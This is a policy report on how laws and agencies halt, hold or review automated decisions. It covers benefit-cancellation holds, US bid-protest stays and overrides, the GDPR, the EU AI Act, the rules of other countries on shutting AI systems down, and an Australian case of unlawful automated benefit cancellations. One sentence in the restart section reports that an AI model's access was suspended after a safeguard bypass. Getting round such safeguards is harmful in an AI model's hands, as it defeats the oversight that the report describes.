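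Overloaded reviewers can easily catch up by releasing cases unread. Releasing a case takes a click, while upholding a flag means writing down reasons and correcting the case. Since only 3 flags in 10 are right, a reviewer who releases everything unread will still be correct 7 times out of 10, and the backlog the manager was watching will shrink. At 13 flags a day, releasing one case a day unread would be enough to stop the backlog growing, but it would wrongly end about 75 benefits a year (250 × 30%).

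The agency can check whether reviewers skim flags when they are busy by comparing the share they uphold in busy and quiet weeks. If they uphold 30% in a quiet week and 20% in a busy one, they are probably skimming, unless the busy week also brought weaker flags.

No realistic number of reviewers could work through a class hold case by case. The faulty rule in the earlier example decides 50 cases a day, about four times what three reviewers can clear, so someone has to decide once whether the rule is right. Under Medicaid, a state may similarly combine hearings if the only issue is one of law or policy.

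### When the time limit runs out

Whether a time limit on reviews protects everyone depends on what happens to cases still undecided when it expires.

If the cancellation goes out when the hold ends, the agency can get its way by leaving the case unreviewed. Some time limits of this kind protect people from officials who never answer. For example, a UK money-laundering rule lets a bank treat official silence as consent to a suspicious payment. If the agency's decision lapses instead, the person who objected gains from delay. The agency then has a reason to hire reviewers, but people also have a reason to submit large numbers of flags.

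With a limit of five working days, 13 flags a day, and three reviewers who start with an empty queue, cases begin to reach the limit after about 12 weeks. After that, about one case a day expires. Releasing the expired cases would wrongly end about 75 benefits a year, while cancelling the decisions would let about 175 people a year keep benefits they no longer qualify for. As with the choice to hold a flagged case, cancelling is the better default unless each mistaken cancellation causes a loss of more than about 430 units. The loss should be much smaller than that if the agency may decide the case again.

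Other systems keep the case open and press the reviewer to decide. In Australian child support, an official has 60 days to decide a parent's objection, or 120 if a parent lives in certain countries abroad. According to Guides to Social Policy Law's *Making a decision to allow or disallow an objection*, the official must still decide after the deadline passes, and a parent can go to court over the delay. Medicaid's usual limit is 90 days from the request, but continued services last until the decision, so a state that misses the limit keeps paying for them. The federal government shares that cost, which somewhat weakens the state's incentive to decide on time.

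Medicaid also has a fast track for people whose life or health is at risk, with time limits of three to seven working days. The invented agency could create a similar track for claimants facing eviction. Taking urgent cases first shifts the waiting to people whom delay would harm less, though it doesn't shorten the queue.

### Why someone else should review the case

An official who reviews her own decision is likely to read the evidence the same way again, and changing her mind means admitting a mistake. Medicaid therefore requires a hearing officer who was not directly involved in the first decision, and Australian child support has a similar rule for its objections officers.

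Those Australian officers must decide the case afresh, not just check the original decision for obvious errors. In one of the guide's examples, a father objects because the first official ignored some of his air fares for visiting his child. By then he also has medical costs for a new baby. The objections officer considers both expenses, though the first official could not have known about the baby.

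A person reviewing an automated decision needs evidence from outside the pipeline, such as the claimant's payslips, and should not be the person who wrote the rule or whose targets depend on it. Almost any human reviewer looks independent when software made the first decision, but a clerk who reruns the same tax match will match the same wrong person. Under Medicaid, the hearing officer can order a second medical assessment at the state's expense, and the patient can read her file before the hearing. These checks take time, so an agency that wants them can't also expect its reviewers to clear 13 cases a day.

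### The automatic stay in US contract disputes

Sometimes waiting does more harm than the disputed decision would. Someone then needs the power to issue a continuation order, which lets processing go on while a stop is in force. The danger is that the operator will use this power whenever a stop is inconvenient.

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 addresses this problem in US federal contracting. A company that loses a bid can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Under the Act, a timely protest automatically stops the contracting agency from awarding the contract or, after the award, from letting work go ahead. The protester doesn't have to prove anything first. The Congressional Research Service (2009) explains that before the Act, many agencies went ahead during a protest, and GAO's ruling came too late to matter.

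GAO has 100 days to decide a bid protest, but most protests end sooner. *Bid Protests*, GAO lawyer Kenneth Patton's 2025 testimony to Congress, gives averages of 23 days for the 10,945 protests that closed early over a decade and 78 days for the 5,797 that went through full development, or about 42 days overall. GAO reports that it met its deadline in every case in fiscal 2026, but it had extended the deadlines of 249 open cases by up to 43 days because of a government shutdown. A stay in one of those cases could presumably have lasted 143 days, to the detriment of the agency and the winning bidder.

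In these results, the action rate depends heavily on what is counted. GAO upheld 43 of the 412 protests it decided on their merits in fiscal 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *2026 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2026). That is 10%, the lowest share in any of its annual reports since 2001. Yet protesters got some relief in about half of all cases, mostly because agencies corrected the problem themselves before GAO ruled. The stay may encourage these corrections, since an agency that can't start work has less to lose by fixing an error. However, the figures don't separate the stay's effect from that of the protest itself.

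Critics say the stay also rewards weak protests, because the company that holds the expiring contract often keeps working, and earning, until GAO decides. This can't happen often at the Defense Department, where protests concerned at most 1.5% of procurements from 2020 to 2024. Congress nevertheless asked GAO how it could make losing protesters pay. Patton replied that GAO was neutral, but warned that such a charge could deter honest protesters, especially the small businesses that bring most protests. A narrower option would take back only the profit the existing contractor earned from an extension during a protest that GAO then dismissed. That would bring contractors closer to the position of Medicaid patients, who already risk having to repay. The Defense Department doesn't record what the stays cost it, so the total is unknown.

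### Overriding the stay

The agency can lift the stay itself. To do so, the head of the procuring activity (the senior official in charge of the purchasing office) must find in writing that "urgent and compelling circumstances" affecting US interests won't permit waiting for GAO's decision, and must notify the head of GAO before going ahead. Once the agency has awarded the contract, the official can instead find that performance is in the country's best interests.

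GAO can't review or reverse this finding. For fiscal 1986 to 1988, GAO counted 193 urgent overrides and 1,434 stayed awards or suspended contracts, or about one urgent override for every seven stops. The Congressional Research Service counted 651 overrides from 2001 to 2007, between 53 and 138 a year. Of the 564 that came after an award, 274 relied on the vaguer "best interests" ground. The current number is unclear because GAO stopped including overrides in its annual reports after fiscal 2002.

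Overriding on best-interests grounds, which are vaguer than urgency, carries a risk for the agency. LexBlog explains that if GAO later upholds the protest, it must disregard the cost and disruption of undoing the contract, so the agency can't use its own progress as an argument for keeping the contract. GAO may consider cost and disruption only if the override was based on urgency.

The Navy made that kind of argument in 1986, when it rejected a GAO recommendation because the construction project in dispute was already 70% complete. GAO investigated because it suspected that the Navy had never stopped work. GAO can only recommend a remedy because, as the Congressional Research Service's *GAO Bid Protests* explains, an arm of Congress may not control executive agencies. Agencies nearly always comply anyway. The Air Force was the only agency to refuse in fiscal 2025, according to GAO, and none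 did in 2026.

### How courts review an override

Only a court can cancel an override, and it has to act fast to make a difference. Life Science Logistics, which had run a warehouse for the national stockpile of medicines, protested on 20 November 2023 after a rival won the next contract. On 7 December the government's purchasing agency overrode the stay on both grounds. The company sued on 13 December, and on 21 December the US Court of Federal Claims ruled that the override was arbitrary. GAO upheld the protest on 27 February. Without the court's ruling, the rival could have been running the warehouse for most of the 82 days between the override and GAO's decision, under an award that GAO found defective.

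The government appealed, arguing that the company should have had to meet the usual test for an injunction, which includes proof of irreparable harm. Stark (2026) rejected this for the appeals court in *Life Science Logistics, LLC v. United States*, holding that a protester has to show only that the override was arbitrary, and the stay then returns automatically. He reasoned that the government's approach would give agencies an incentive to override more stays, perhaps all of them, and leave protesters to prove why each should return. His ruling came in April 2026, more than two years after the dispute had ended, so in practice only the trial court's quick decision can restore a stay in time.

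Courts still give agencies wide discretion. Pillsbury's *Automatic Stay, Manual Override*, a law firm's account of a February 2026 ruling for the Army, lists what an agency must weigh: the harm from waiting, the alternatives, the costs and benefits, and the effect on competition and the integrity of the process. The protester in that case lost partly because it did little more than disagree with the Army's judgement. Alternatives seem to matter a good deal. The Bureau of Prisons lost an earlier case because its existing contractor could have continued the service during the protest.

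In March 2026 a federal training agency overrode a stay two days after the protest, saying its facilities couldn't take another 500 trainees a day. PubKGroup's *COFC Rejects Protester’s Attempt to Enjoin Agency’s Override of CICA Stay* reports that the court accepted the override because the agency had considered hotels and short-term rentals and explained why they wouldn't work. The protester had also waited 14 days to sue, which used up a third of the remaining construction time and weakened its claim of irreparable harm.

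Some protesters can't get an override reviewed. *Judge Says DLH Can't Challenge NIH Stay Override* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports a September ruling that DLH, which was unable to perform the NIH contract, could not challenge the override. This rule may make sense between competing businesses, but it would be a mistake in a benefit system, because a claimant who turns out not to qualify may still be the one who notices that the agency had no good reason to continue.

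### A continuation order for the invented agency

The agency could copy much of this, with some changes. It should give the power to order processing to resume to a senior official outside the team that runs the pipeline, since the US model leaves the decision with the office that wants the contract to go ahead. The official would name the cases, state in writing why they can't wait and which alternatives she rejected, and send this to the reviewer before anything goes out. Her order would expire after five working days, and the hold would return unless she made a new finding on current facts. An independent reviewer could cancel the order sooner. The agency should also publish how many of these orders it issues, because a rising number would suggest that its stops no longer bind.

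A continuation order can't give an agency legal authority it lacks. Suppose a lawyer holds all emergency payments because the delegation behind them has expired, and 40 families are due money on Friday. Waiting would harm the families, but urgency doesn't renew the delegation. Federal agencies may override a contract stay because Congress gave them that power. The benefit agency would have to find another lawful way to pay the families, such as by having an official with undisputed authority approve each payment by hand.

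### Restarting after a fault

A reviewer can end the hold on one case by deciding it. Restarting a class of cases or a whole pipeline takes more than that, and the law offers little guidance for AI systems. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that none fully explains when operation may resume. Even so, access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 returned in stages in 2026, after the company blocked the safeguard bypass that the US government had cited when it ordered the suspension.

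The agency first has to find the cause. If staff only reversed the 30 wrong cancellations from the day of the flag, the faulty rule would produce 30 more the next day. They also need to know why nobody caught the fault before the rule went live, or the next update may introduce a similar one.

The held cases are a good test of the corrected rule. After 10 working days, the class hold contains about 500 cases, of which the old rule got 300 wrong. The corrected rule should leave those 300 benefits alone and cancel the other 200. To check this, reviewers have to decide a random sample by hand without seeing the software's answers. Under the earlier figures, a hold on a class is worth keeping while more than 4.8% of its decisions are wrong. If the corrected rule makes no mistakes in 62 sampled cases, the agency can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 4.8%. If the agency decides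 in advance to allow one mistake, it needs a sample of 98 cases.

The sample needs its own reviewers, because the three regular reviewers can take only 2 more cases a day, and using that spare capacity would let the ordinary queue grow. One extra reviewer would need 16 working days to review 62 cases, and two would need 8.

While they work, other staff can trace everyone the faulty rule affected before the stop, including people who never complained. Medicaid rules require states to make corrective payments back to the date of the wrong action. They also let states use federal money to extend a favorable hearing decision to people in the same situation who didn't object.

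Even a well-tested rule should return in stages. In the first days, the agency might process 5 of the class's 50 daily cases, with a person checking each one before the payment instruction goes out, then 25 with spot checks, and then all 50. The older held cases need a fresh tax match, because a claimant who no longer qualified three weeks ago may have lost her job since and may qualify again. Before the first stage, the agency should write down which results would bring back the hold, such as a second wrong cancellation among the first 50 cases. If one of them occurs, the software should restore the hold without waiting for a meeting.

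## Which laws require a halt and which only a record or a review

Under the GDPR, the same complaint can lead to a binding stop or to a logged objection, depending on which right the claimant uses. Suppose the invented benefit agency is in an EU country and is about to cut off the claimant whose file contains another person's tax record. If she disputes the record under Article 18, the agency must stop using it while checking whether it is accurate. If she instead asks for a human review of the automated decision under Article 22, the agency may end her benefit first and review the case afterwards.

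The table sorts the main rules by effect. A gate means nothing happens until a person acts, even if nobody has objected. The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps such as Uber. M-25-21 is a White House budget office memorandum on how US federal agencies use AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most powerful AI models.

| Effect | Rule | Who may trigger it | What must stop | For how long | Who may lift it |
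|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | No flag needed | Acting on certain biometric matches | Until two people confirm the match | Those two people |
| Gate | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | No flag needed | Suspending or closing a worker's account by software alone | Until a person decides | The person who decides |
| Hold | GDPR, Article 18 | The person the data describes | Most uses of the disputed data | While the organisation checks | The organisation, after telling the person |
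| Hold | GDPR, Article 21 | The person the data describes | Processing that person's data | Permanently, unless an exception applies | The organisation, if it shows compelling grounds |
| System stop | EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The organisation using the system | Its own use of the system | Not specified | Not specified |
| System stop | EU AI Act, Articles 20 and 79 | The provider or a national authority | Sale or use of the system, if nobody corrects it | Not specified | Not specified |
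| System stop | US memorandum M-25-21 | The federal agency itself | AI that lacks required safeguards | Until it complies | The agency, which can also waive a safeguard |
| System stop | Korea's informatization act, Article 60(3) | The head of any central government agency | The system or service | Not specified | Not specified |
| Review | GDPR, Article 22(3), and UK GDPR, Article 22C | The person affected | Nothing | – | – |
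| Record | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer, which must report incidents | Nothing | – | – |

### Holding one person's data

Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person who contests the accuracy of her data can require an organisation to restrict its use of the data while it checks. The organisation may still store the data, but may otherwise use it only with her consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for important reasons of public interest. It must tell her before it lifts the restriction, which gives her a chance to go to the regulator or a court, though Article 18 sets no minimum notice period.

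The consent exception helps when a freeze would hurt the person who requested it. An applicant who thinks the agency has overstated her income can let the agency use the disputed figure to pay her while it checks.

Article 18 can be too slow to work as a stop. Organisations must act on a request without undue delay and within a month, or three months for complex requests. A payment instruction due the same afternoon may go out before anyone reads the request, unless the agency has connected incoming requests to its hold list. Contesting accuracy also doesn't help a claimant who accepts every fact in her file but thinks the cancellation rule is wrong. Nor does restricting the tax record restart a benefit that has already ended.

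Article 21 lets a person object to the processing itself, on grounds relating to her own situation. The organisation must then stop, unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests or it needs the data for legal claims. While it weighs those grounds, she can have the data restricted under Article 18. Together, the two articles come close to a complete binding stop, with a trigger, a suspension, a review and notice before the restriction is lifted.

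The right to object applies when an organisation relies on a public task or its own legitimate interests as the legal basis for using the data. It doesn't cover a company that needs the data to perform a contract or an agency that is legally obliged to process it. The organisation also decides whether to accept the objection, so anyone who wants an independent decision has to complain to a regulator or sue.

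### Article 22 and the Uber fine

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. It has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, notes that two of these three exceptions explicitly require a chance to contest the decision with a human. Article 22 therefore bars such a decision when no exception applies. When one does apply, the person can get a review, but the article does not postpone the decision until the review is over.

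The Dutch Data Protection Authority enforced the requirement for human intervention on 17 August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000 for cutting off drivers automatically between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, for example of taking detours to inflate fares. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, some permanently, according to the authority. The French regulator, CNIL, had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL wrote in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the suspensions counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at the decisions first, as quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million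 euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

Uber disputes both the facts and the amount of the fine. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivation, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes fraud suspensions and other years, and the authority hasn't published a total, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the fine is proportionate. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%. Uber says it ended the automated fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

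Uber has appealed the decision and is still contesting Dutch fines from 2023 and 2024. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under challenge. The decision is good evidence of how the Dutch regulator reads Article 22, but the courts may read it differently.

The fraud suspensions complicate the case for more binding stops, because each suspension was itself a hold. When a monitor flagged possible fraud, the software kept the driver from working until the matter was settled. That protected passengers from inflated fares, but it took away the driver's income before any person had looked at the evidence. The invented agency avoids this problem when it holds a cancellation, because the claimant keeps getting paid. But an automatic hold on payments it suspects are fraudulent could itself be an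 unlawful automated decision. The agency should have a person confirm such a hold before it takes effect, or keep paying a basic amount in the meantime.

According to the National Law Review, routinely approving the system's recommendation is unlikely to count as human intervention. The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 requires that the reviewer have real authority to overrule the software and use it when necessary. People also have to know that they can ask for human intervention. In a survey the authority published in 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to it.

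Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions, may also become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which these decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an organisation could leave a decision to software even if a human could have made it.

### The Platform Work Directive

Under Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through an app. The worker can then demand a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply in writing, but the account can stay closed during the review. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

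The directive also covers faults in the system as a whole. If a platform's evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that violated workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent more such decisions, including, where appropriate, changing the system or no longer using it. Platforms must carry out an evaluation at least every two years, so a faulty rule could run for nearly two years before an evaluation reveals it.

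EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until a country does so, the directive doesn't normally bind private companies there. A driver in a country that misses the deadline would still have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### The UK after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

Britain has moved towards allowing automated decisions and reviewing them later. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation can use its own legitimate interests as the legal basis for many of these decisions, which Mills & Reeve describe as more permissive than the EU's rules. In return, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention, and contest it. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains these safeguards in its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026).

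These safeguards all apply after the software has made its decision. The organisation has a month to act on a request, plus two more if it is complex. The draft guidance does not require the organisation to suspend the decision in the meantime. A claimant on 600 a month could lose 600 during an ordinary review, or 1,800 if the agency takes the full extension, though she may get the money back later. If her complaint is that the tax record belongs to someone else, she would do better to dispute its accuracy, because Article 18 remains part of UK law.

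The guidance is stricter about the quality of the review. The reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome and access to the original facts, and must consider any new evidence from the person affected. Spot checks don't count, because that person must be able to start the review. The ICO also wants organisations to track the results, since frequent changes to decisions may indicate a fault in the system. This is a sensible use of the action rate, but a faulty system can keep running while the organisation gathers enough results to notice the fault.

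### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's stopping rules mostly apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for public benefits. They may not cover the invented agency's pipeline, because the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion, so a simple rule that cuts off someone's income can fall under it.

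Article 14(4) requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or market them under their own name, to supply them in a form that lets the people overseeing them intervene in both of the ways discussed earlier. In the official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, point (d) covers overriding an output, and point (e) covers interrupting the system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. Article 14(4) doesn't require anyone to stop the system.

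Article 14(5) is much closer to a binding stop. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person misses one false match in five, two people judging independently will together miss only one in 25, but they will still miss one in five if the second simply agrees with the first. National or EU law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are some of the most likely users.

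Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. "Reason to consider" is a low threshold, which suits a stop meant to prevent serious harm. However, the deployer decides whether the threshold has been reached and, as Perez points out, monitors the system using instructions the provider wrote. The people affected have much less power. They can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision and complain to the authority, which only has to take the complaint into account.

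Providers have their own duty under Article 20 to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system when they have reason to think it breaks the rules. If the national authority finds a non-compliant system that presents a risk, Article 79 lets the authority give the operator up to 15 working days to fix or remove it before the authority intervenes. The invented agency wrongly cancels 30 people's benefits a day, so 450 people could lose theirs in that time unless the agency suspended the system itself.

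Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The authorities' powers under Articles 82 and 83 have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, and Article 83 covers formal failings such as missing paperwork. Until the postponed duties begin, an authority can't use a breach of them as grounds for ordering a stop.

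### Who can order a halt under the AI Act

The Act will leave gaps even when all of its duties apply. An authority can order a system off the market or out of service, but it can't order anyone to press the stop button that Article 14 requires. The Act doesn't define a safe state, name anyone who may approve a restart, or require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running. Providers must report serious incidents, but they have from two to 15 days to do so, depending on the incident.

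Responsibility can also move away from the company best able to act. A company that puts its own brand on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes its provider. The company that trained the underlying model may still be running it, but owes the new provider only cooperation, information and technical access. Perez notes that the Act ties this help to compliance checks and doesn't mention stopping.

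The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, which other companies build into their own products. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a strong power, but it governs the model's availability, so withdrawing a model wouldn't recall thousands of wrong letters that a company had already used it to send.

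### The United States and Korea

M-25-21, the White House memorandum of April 2025, covers federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that serve as a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum safeguards in place, including testing, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using any high-impact system that lacks the required safeguards, even if no one has proved that it caused harm.

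An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Such a waiver resembles a continuation order issued in advance. It has the same weakness as stay overrides in US contract disputes, because the agency that wants to keep the system running also grants the waiver. The memorandum is an instruction within the executive branch, and a claimant can't normally enforce it in court.

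American law mostly requires records from private AI developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law gives the office that receives the report the power to stop the model. From January 2027, Colorado will let people request a human review of an adverse automated decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

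Korean law lets the government require an emergency shutdown. Under Article 60(3) of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate one to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the science minister may only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function, so a company could receive a request it has no technical means to carry out. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, funds research into building such a function. It also lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation, which will often be too slow in an emergency.

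Spreading the power across the whole government makes it more likely that someone can act, but also that agencies will disagree or wait for each other. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns duties more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority, which can also order a suspension when necessary.

### How many AI laws contain a binding stop

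Perez surveyed forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, from statutes and treaties to technical standards and company policies. He looked for a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a requirement to build in the ability to halt. A provision counted only if it was binding and could interrupt a system's operation or a service. He also recorded whether each halt applied to the running system, a service or its use, market availability, or development and deployment.

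Seven instruments qualified: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, both Korean acts and Vietnam's law. Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a running system. None of the seven fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

The count is low partly because of which texts are among the forty. Thirteen are American statutes on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately although they deal with the same problem. Many others are voluntary, so they cannot impose a binding duty. If we count the chatbot statutes as one and exclude the voluntary texts, the US executive order and the international instruments, 14 national and regional laws remain, and half of them have a binding stop.

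Two of the seven laws barely belong in the count. California's AI Transparency Act requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. This rule has little to do with stopping a dangerous system. Korea's newer act qualifies only because an order to end a violation may force a company to withdraw its service.

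The survey also leaves out many rules that can stop a decision about one person. Perez excluded laws on existing activities that now use AI, bans on particular outputs, and measures against single users. The forty laws don't include the GDPR, the Platform Work Directive, or the rules for banks and trading firms. Perez gives the example of an excluded Texas law on firms that decide whether a patient's treatment is medically necessary. It forbids them to use an automated system to make an adverse decision, even partly, which is stricter than Article 22. Perez describes the list as probably not exhaustive, and he relied on unofficial translations of the Chinese and Vietnamese laws. His count is a fair measure of how rarely AI-specific law provides for stopping a system, but a poor guide to whether a claimant can have her own case put on hold.

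### Should more laws require a stop?

When a law requires only a review, the person affected carries the burden of delay, and the organisation has little reason to hurry. Requiring a hold shifts that burden to the organisation and gives it a reason to finish the review quickly. The hold also protects people from losses that a later payment can't repair, such as an eviction.

However, an automatic hold is expensive. If a law kept every flagged benefit in payment for a month, and 3 of the invented agency's 10 daily flags were right, then for each day's flags the agency would pay 1,800 to people who qualify and 4,200 to people who don't. The hold is worthwhile only if losing a month's benefit harms an entitled claimant more than 2.3 times as much as overpaying the same sum harms the agency. That seems likely for people who live on the benefit, but much less likely for a customer disputing a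 late fee.

If a flag guarantees another month of benefit, more people will raise one, and some may do so only to get the extra month. With the earlier values for harm and delay, a hold stops being worthwhile when fewer than 4.8% of flags are right. If the number of good flags stayed at 3 a day, that would take more than 63 flags a day. The three reviewers would fall behind at 13 a day, so a law that gives people a right to a hold also has to provide for enough reviewers. Requiring repayment from people who lose, as Medicaid allows, would deter some weak flags but also some good ones.

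A hold can also endanger others. If passengers report that a driver is dangerous, keeping his account open during a month-long review would put strangers at risk. The law should instead require a person to review the evidence within hours, with the account suspended in the meantime if the danger is serious. Whether a challenge should postpone a decision depends on who the delay could harm, so one rule for all automated decisions would be a mistake.

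Duties to stop whole systems raise similar problems on a larger scale. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of powerful models to be able to shut them down completely and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a stop after an incident of a kind the bill defines. Such an order could cut off hospitals and businesses that had nothing to do with the incident, and an impostor could try to issue one.

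Perez favours stronger duties but would limit the orders. Each order would have to identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons, spare other users as far as possible, and expire soon unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. Companies would have to verify that an order was genuine before obeying it. He would also have the law require a delay before certain actions become irreversible. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, or a company would keep deleted files recoverable for a time. A delay is much less disruptive than stopping a system, and it works even if nobody has noticed a fault yet. Medicaid's ten days' notice works the same way.

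## Evidence from public benefit and debt systems

In April 2022 a new Australian law let officials decide whether to cancel certain job seekers' benefits, but software kept cancelling them automatically for almost 27 months. Several people raised the problem during that time, and one agency had asked about it before Parliament passed the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman has traced what happened to each of these warnings, so the case is unusually well documented.

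### "Must" becomes "may"

The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, penalises people on unemployment and similar benefits who miss appointments, apply for too few jobs or fail other set tasks. Private companies called providers set most of the tasks and report failures. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and the payments agency, Services Australia, decides on the penalties. The benefit is already below the poverty line, and someone who keeps failing loses one week's payment, then two. At the third penalty they lose the benefit entirely and have to wait four weeks before payments can resume.

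Before the third penalty, a Services Australia officer spoke to the person and decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer recorded no reasonable excuse, the computer cancelled the payment. This was lawful as long as the law said that the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment. On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may", so the officer also had to consider whether cancelling was appropriate, for instance when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

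Parliament had in effect required officers to answer the new question before every cancellation, but neither agency changed the software or the procedure, so officers never reached it. An officer who thought a cancellation too harsh could apparently prevent it only by recording an excuse she didn't believe. By 4 July 2024 the agencies had made 985 of these unlawful decisions, affecting 964 people. (Some press reports give 9,642 because they read a footnote mark as a digit.) First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but on average 16% of the people using the provider-run service, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the second report on the case.

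Unlike many automated systems, this one had a person talk to the job seeker before each cancellation, and those conversations changed some results. Over the same period, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported at this stage and overturned 27% of them, for reasons such as illness or going to the right appointment on the wrong day. Officers seem to have listened, but they were deciding only whether the person had an excuse, and a job seeker on the phone was unlikely to tell them that the law now required a second decision.

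Objecting did not prevent a suspension either. At this stage of the framework, the system suspended a person's payment as soon as the provider reported a failure, while people at earlier stages first had five business days to explain. Thousands of people with good excuses presumably went without payment until an officer accepted their explanations.

### What happened to each warning

Services Australia gave the first warning in April 2021, when DEWR consulted it on a draft of the law. It asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet about this and its other questions. The agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them, and that they could reassess if any effects came to light. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and later had no record of how it had settled the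 question.

Inside DEWR, the policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the automated process worked. The lawyers had not designed the new wording to support automated decisions, and they assumed that the policy team understood that wording. A written answer to Services Australia's question would probably have exposed the misunderstanding a year before it hurt anyone. DEWR could have required that answer before bringing the new law into operation, which would have made the logged objection a binding stop with almost no extra work.

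Quality checks didn't catch the error either. Both agencies assumed that the automation was lawful, so a cancellation that followed the usual procedure looked correct. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish that DEWR's software tests checked the system against the law.

In September 2023, outside lawyers noticed the problem while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice and received a draft in March 2024. The department's Secretary, Natalie James, paused the cancellations on 4 July, before the final advice arrived in September 2024.

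The official accounts describe a faster response. The responsible minister, Murray Watt, said that DEWR paused cancellations as soon as it received advice that they were arguably invalid, Region reported. DEWR says it became concerned in July 2024. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with the arrival of a draft in March. If a draft doesn't count as advice, James acted about two months before she received any, so she didn't need to wait for the final version.

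The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. He was much firmer that it should have paused in March, when the draft showed that the risk was close to a certainty. In his view, DEWR chose to let job seekers bear the consequences of a possible error rather than bear them itself.

The costs support pausing at the earlier date, September 2023. If the 985 cancellations came at an even pace of about 1.2 a day, roughly 350 followed the lawyers' warning and about 130 followed the draft advice. Even if all 350 had been lawful, the earlier pause would have cost about A$500,000 in extra benefits, based on the average of A$1,445 paid to each person DEWR has since compensated. By comparison, DEWR spent A$1.256 billion on the wider employment programme in 2024–25. Some job seekers might have neglected their tasks if they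 had known about a pause, but DEWR didn't announce the one in July, so few would have known.

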